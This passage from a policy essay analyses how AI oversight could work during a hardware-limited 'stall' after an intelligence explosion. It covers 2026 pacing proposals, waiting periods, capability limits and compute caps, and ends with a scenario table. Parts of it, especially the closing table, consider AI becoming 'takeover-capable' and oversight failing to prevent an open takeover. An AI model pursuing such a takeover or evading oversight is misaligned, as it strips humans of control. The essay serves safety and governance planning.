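Agreements to share power are also easier before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources available after superintelligence to a 20% chance of controlling everything. A winner would have no reason to offer that deal afterwards. A stall might reopen the opportunity for a while, because shrinking software leads would make the outcome less certain. But the countries with the most chips and factories would already expect to do well in the next phase, so there would be less uncertainty than before the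 acceleration.

Governments also need to arrange their own access to AI in advance. When MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing, US and British civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best public models. If that continued, the officials supervising developers during a stall would lack the expert AI advice that the developers had. Access would be even harder if companies kept their best models for internal use.

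MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing in advance on a clear sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. People could agree on a similar sign for a stall, for example that software progress at all the leading companies has stayed below twice its old pace for six months. This could save much of the time people would otherwise spend arguing about whether the stall was real.

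Forecasts from late 2026 leave little time for such preparations. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. Jurkovic (*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, 2026) argues that if the leading company fails to solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause or very strong pacing within 6 to 12 months. He wants outside organisations to prepare by measuring AI progress, the automation of research and how companies divide their computing power. The same measurements would help identify a stall, so they would be useful for both warning windows.

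### What the 2026 pacing proposals would do in a stall

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed ways to slow AI down while software was still speeding up. Their proposals would work differently if hardware were already the constraint.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but wants a legal limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

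Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of each measure. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI), so the agreement between the two estimates does not independently confirm either one.

| Measure | Estimated delay while software is accelerating |
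|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to a superhuman AI researcher, and 3.5–5 months to top-expert-dominating AI |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks to top-expert-dominating AI and 37 days to superintelligence |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |

Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small model improvement. The delays are still short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The training delay has even less effect because research continues throughout, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates it.

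Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day waiting period far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of ability, and six such waits add up to only 84 days. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the US Food and Drug Administration has to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, so a 14-day wait would end before the agency could announce and hold one.

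A 60- to 90-day waiting period would slow progress even less in a stall, because new AI researchers add little when research is short of chips or software has few gains left. If the chip stock doubled every year, it would grow by about 19% during a 90-day wait, whether or not the new model was helping with research. But the wait would also hurt companies less, so governments could lengthen it more easily. Evaluators would have three months to examine a model, and it would still be close to the frontier when they finished.

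However, the rule might not cover the work that matters most in a stall. Anthropic's version covers research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models, and it isn't clear whether that includes designing chips, raising factory yields or planning construction. Those jobs could do the most to restart progress, so a useful waiting period would have to cover them explicitly.

If software had reached an efficiency limit, a six-week delay in training could hold back the next model by almost six weeks instead of two or three days, because the company would discover few better methods in the meantime. That is about 15 times as long, but it would add only 4–12% to a stall of one to three years. If compute were the bottleneck, the company could run experiments on the chips it had reserved for training and recover some of the lost time.

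**Capability limits.** OpenAI's leaders want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin reports that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

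Companies might accept such limits more readily in a stall. If the next threshold were far above their current models, nobody could reach it soon without much more hardware, so companies would give up little at first by agreeing. Outsiders can also observe large hardware projects more easily than new algorithms. But OpenAI's leaders want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If AI had already passed that threshold when the stall came, a rule about the next step up would be too late, and governments would have to restrict models that companies were already using, which is much harder.

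**Limits on research computing.** Lifland favors capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. If a compute bottleneck were holding software back, a cap would tighten it. If twice as many chips let software improve 1.5 to 2 times as fast, halving the chips for research would slow improvement by a third to a half. Near an efficiency limit, there would be less software progress to slow, but a cap that also covered training could still keep new chips out of ever larger training runs. A cap would probably prolong a stall more than the other measures would, provided that inspectors could verify how companies used their chips.

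Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and governments to be able to block either step. These rules would suit a stall well, because the largest gains would probably come from training runs made possible by new data centres, and inspectors would know roughly when to expect them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum and leave US states free to go further. California, which Jurkovic considers one of the most promising places to seek a pause, could then set conditions even if Congress did little.

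Voluntary restraint is less reliable. Anthropic's 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days its chief executive recommends for the industry. The Straits Times links the gap to pressure from competitors and investors, and both pressures could continue during a stall. A company that had spent heavily on new data centres would want to use them as soon as they opened.

### Early or late, with slow or fast hardware

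How long people could rely on construction to slow AI depends on how quickly AI would speed up physical technology, and people disagree about that. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect it to match human thinking soon but to change the physical world slowly. She asks them to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work in fields such as computer hardware, batteries and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. The higher their estimate, the shorter the stall they should expect, from a long one at two years to a very short one at fifty.

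The four cases in the table below are an inference from the arguments and estimates above, and none of the sources sets them out. An early stall comes at around 1 OOM, before AI is takeover-capable. A late stall comes after AI has become takeover-capable, probably by 6 OOMs. A stall at 3 OOMs could be either. Fast progress takes about three years or more to return with slow hardware, and a year or less with fast hardware.

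| | Slow hardware | Fast hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Early stall** | Oversight could do the most here. Governments could pass new laws, negotiate limits on research computing and make chip deliveries depend on safety tests. AI could help with safety research while experts could still check its work. | Governments could use inspection powers and agreements they had prepared in advance, and test models before large new data centres opened. They would have little time for new laws or treaties. |
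| **Late stall** | If AI was aligned and its owners obeyed the law, governments could use the time to spread power more widely and limit further growth. If not, slow construction might delay an open takeover, but oversight probably couldn't prevent one. | Oversight could add very little. The outcome would depend almost entirely on alignment, security and limits on power from before the software acceleration. |
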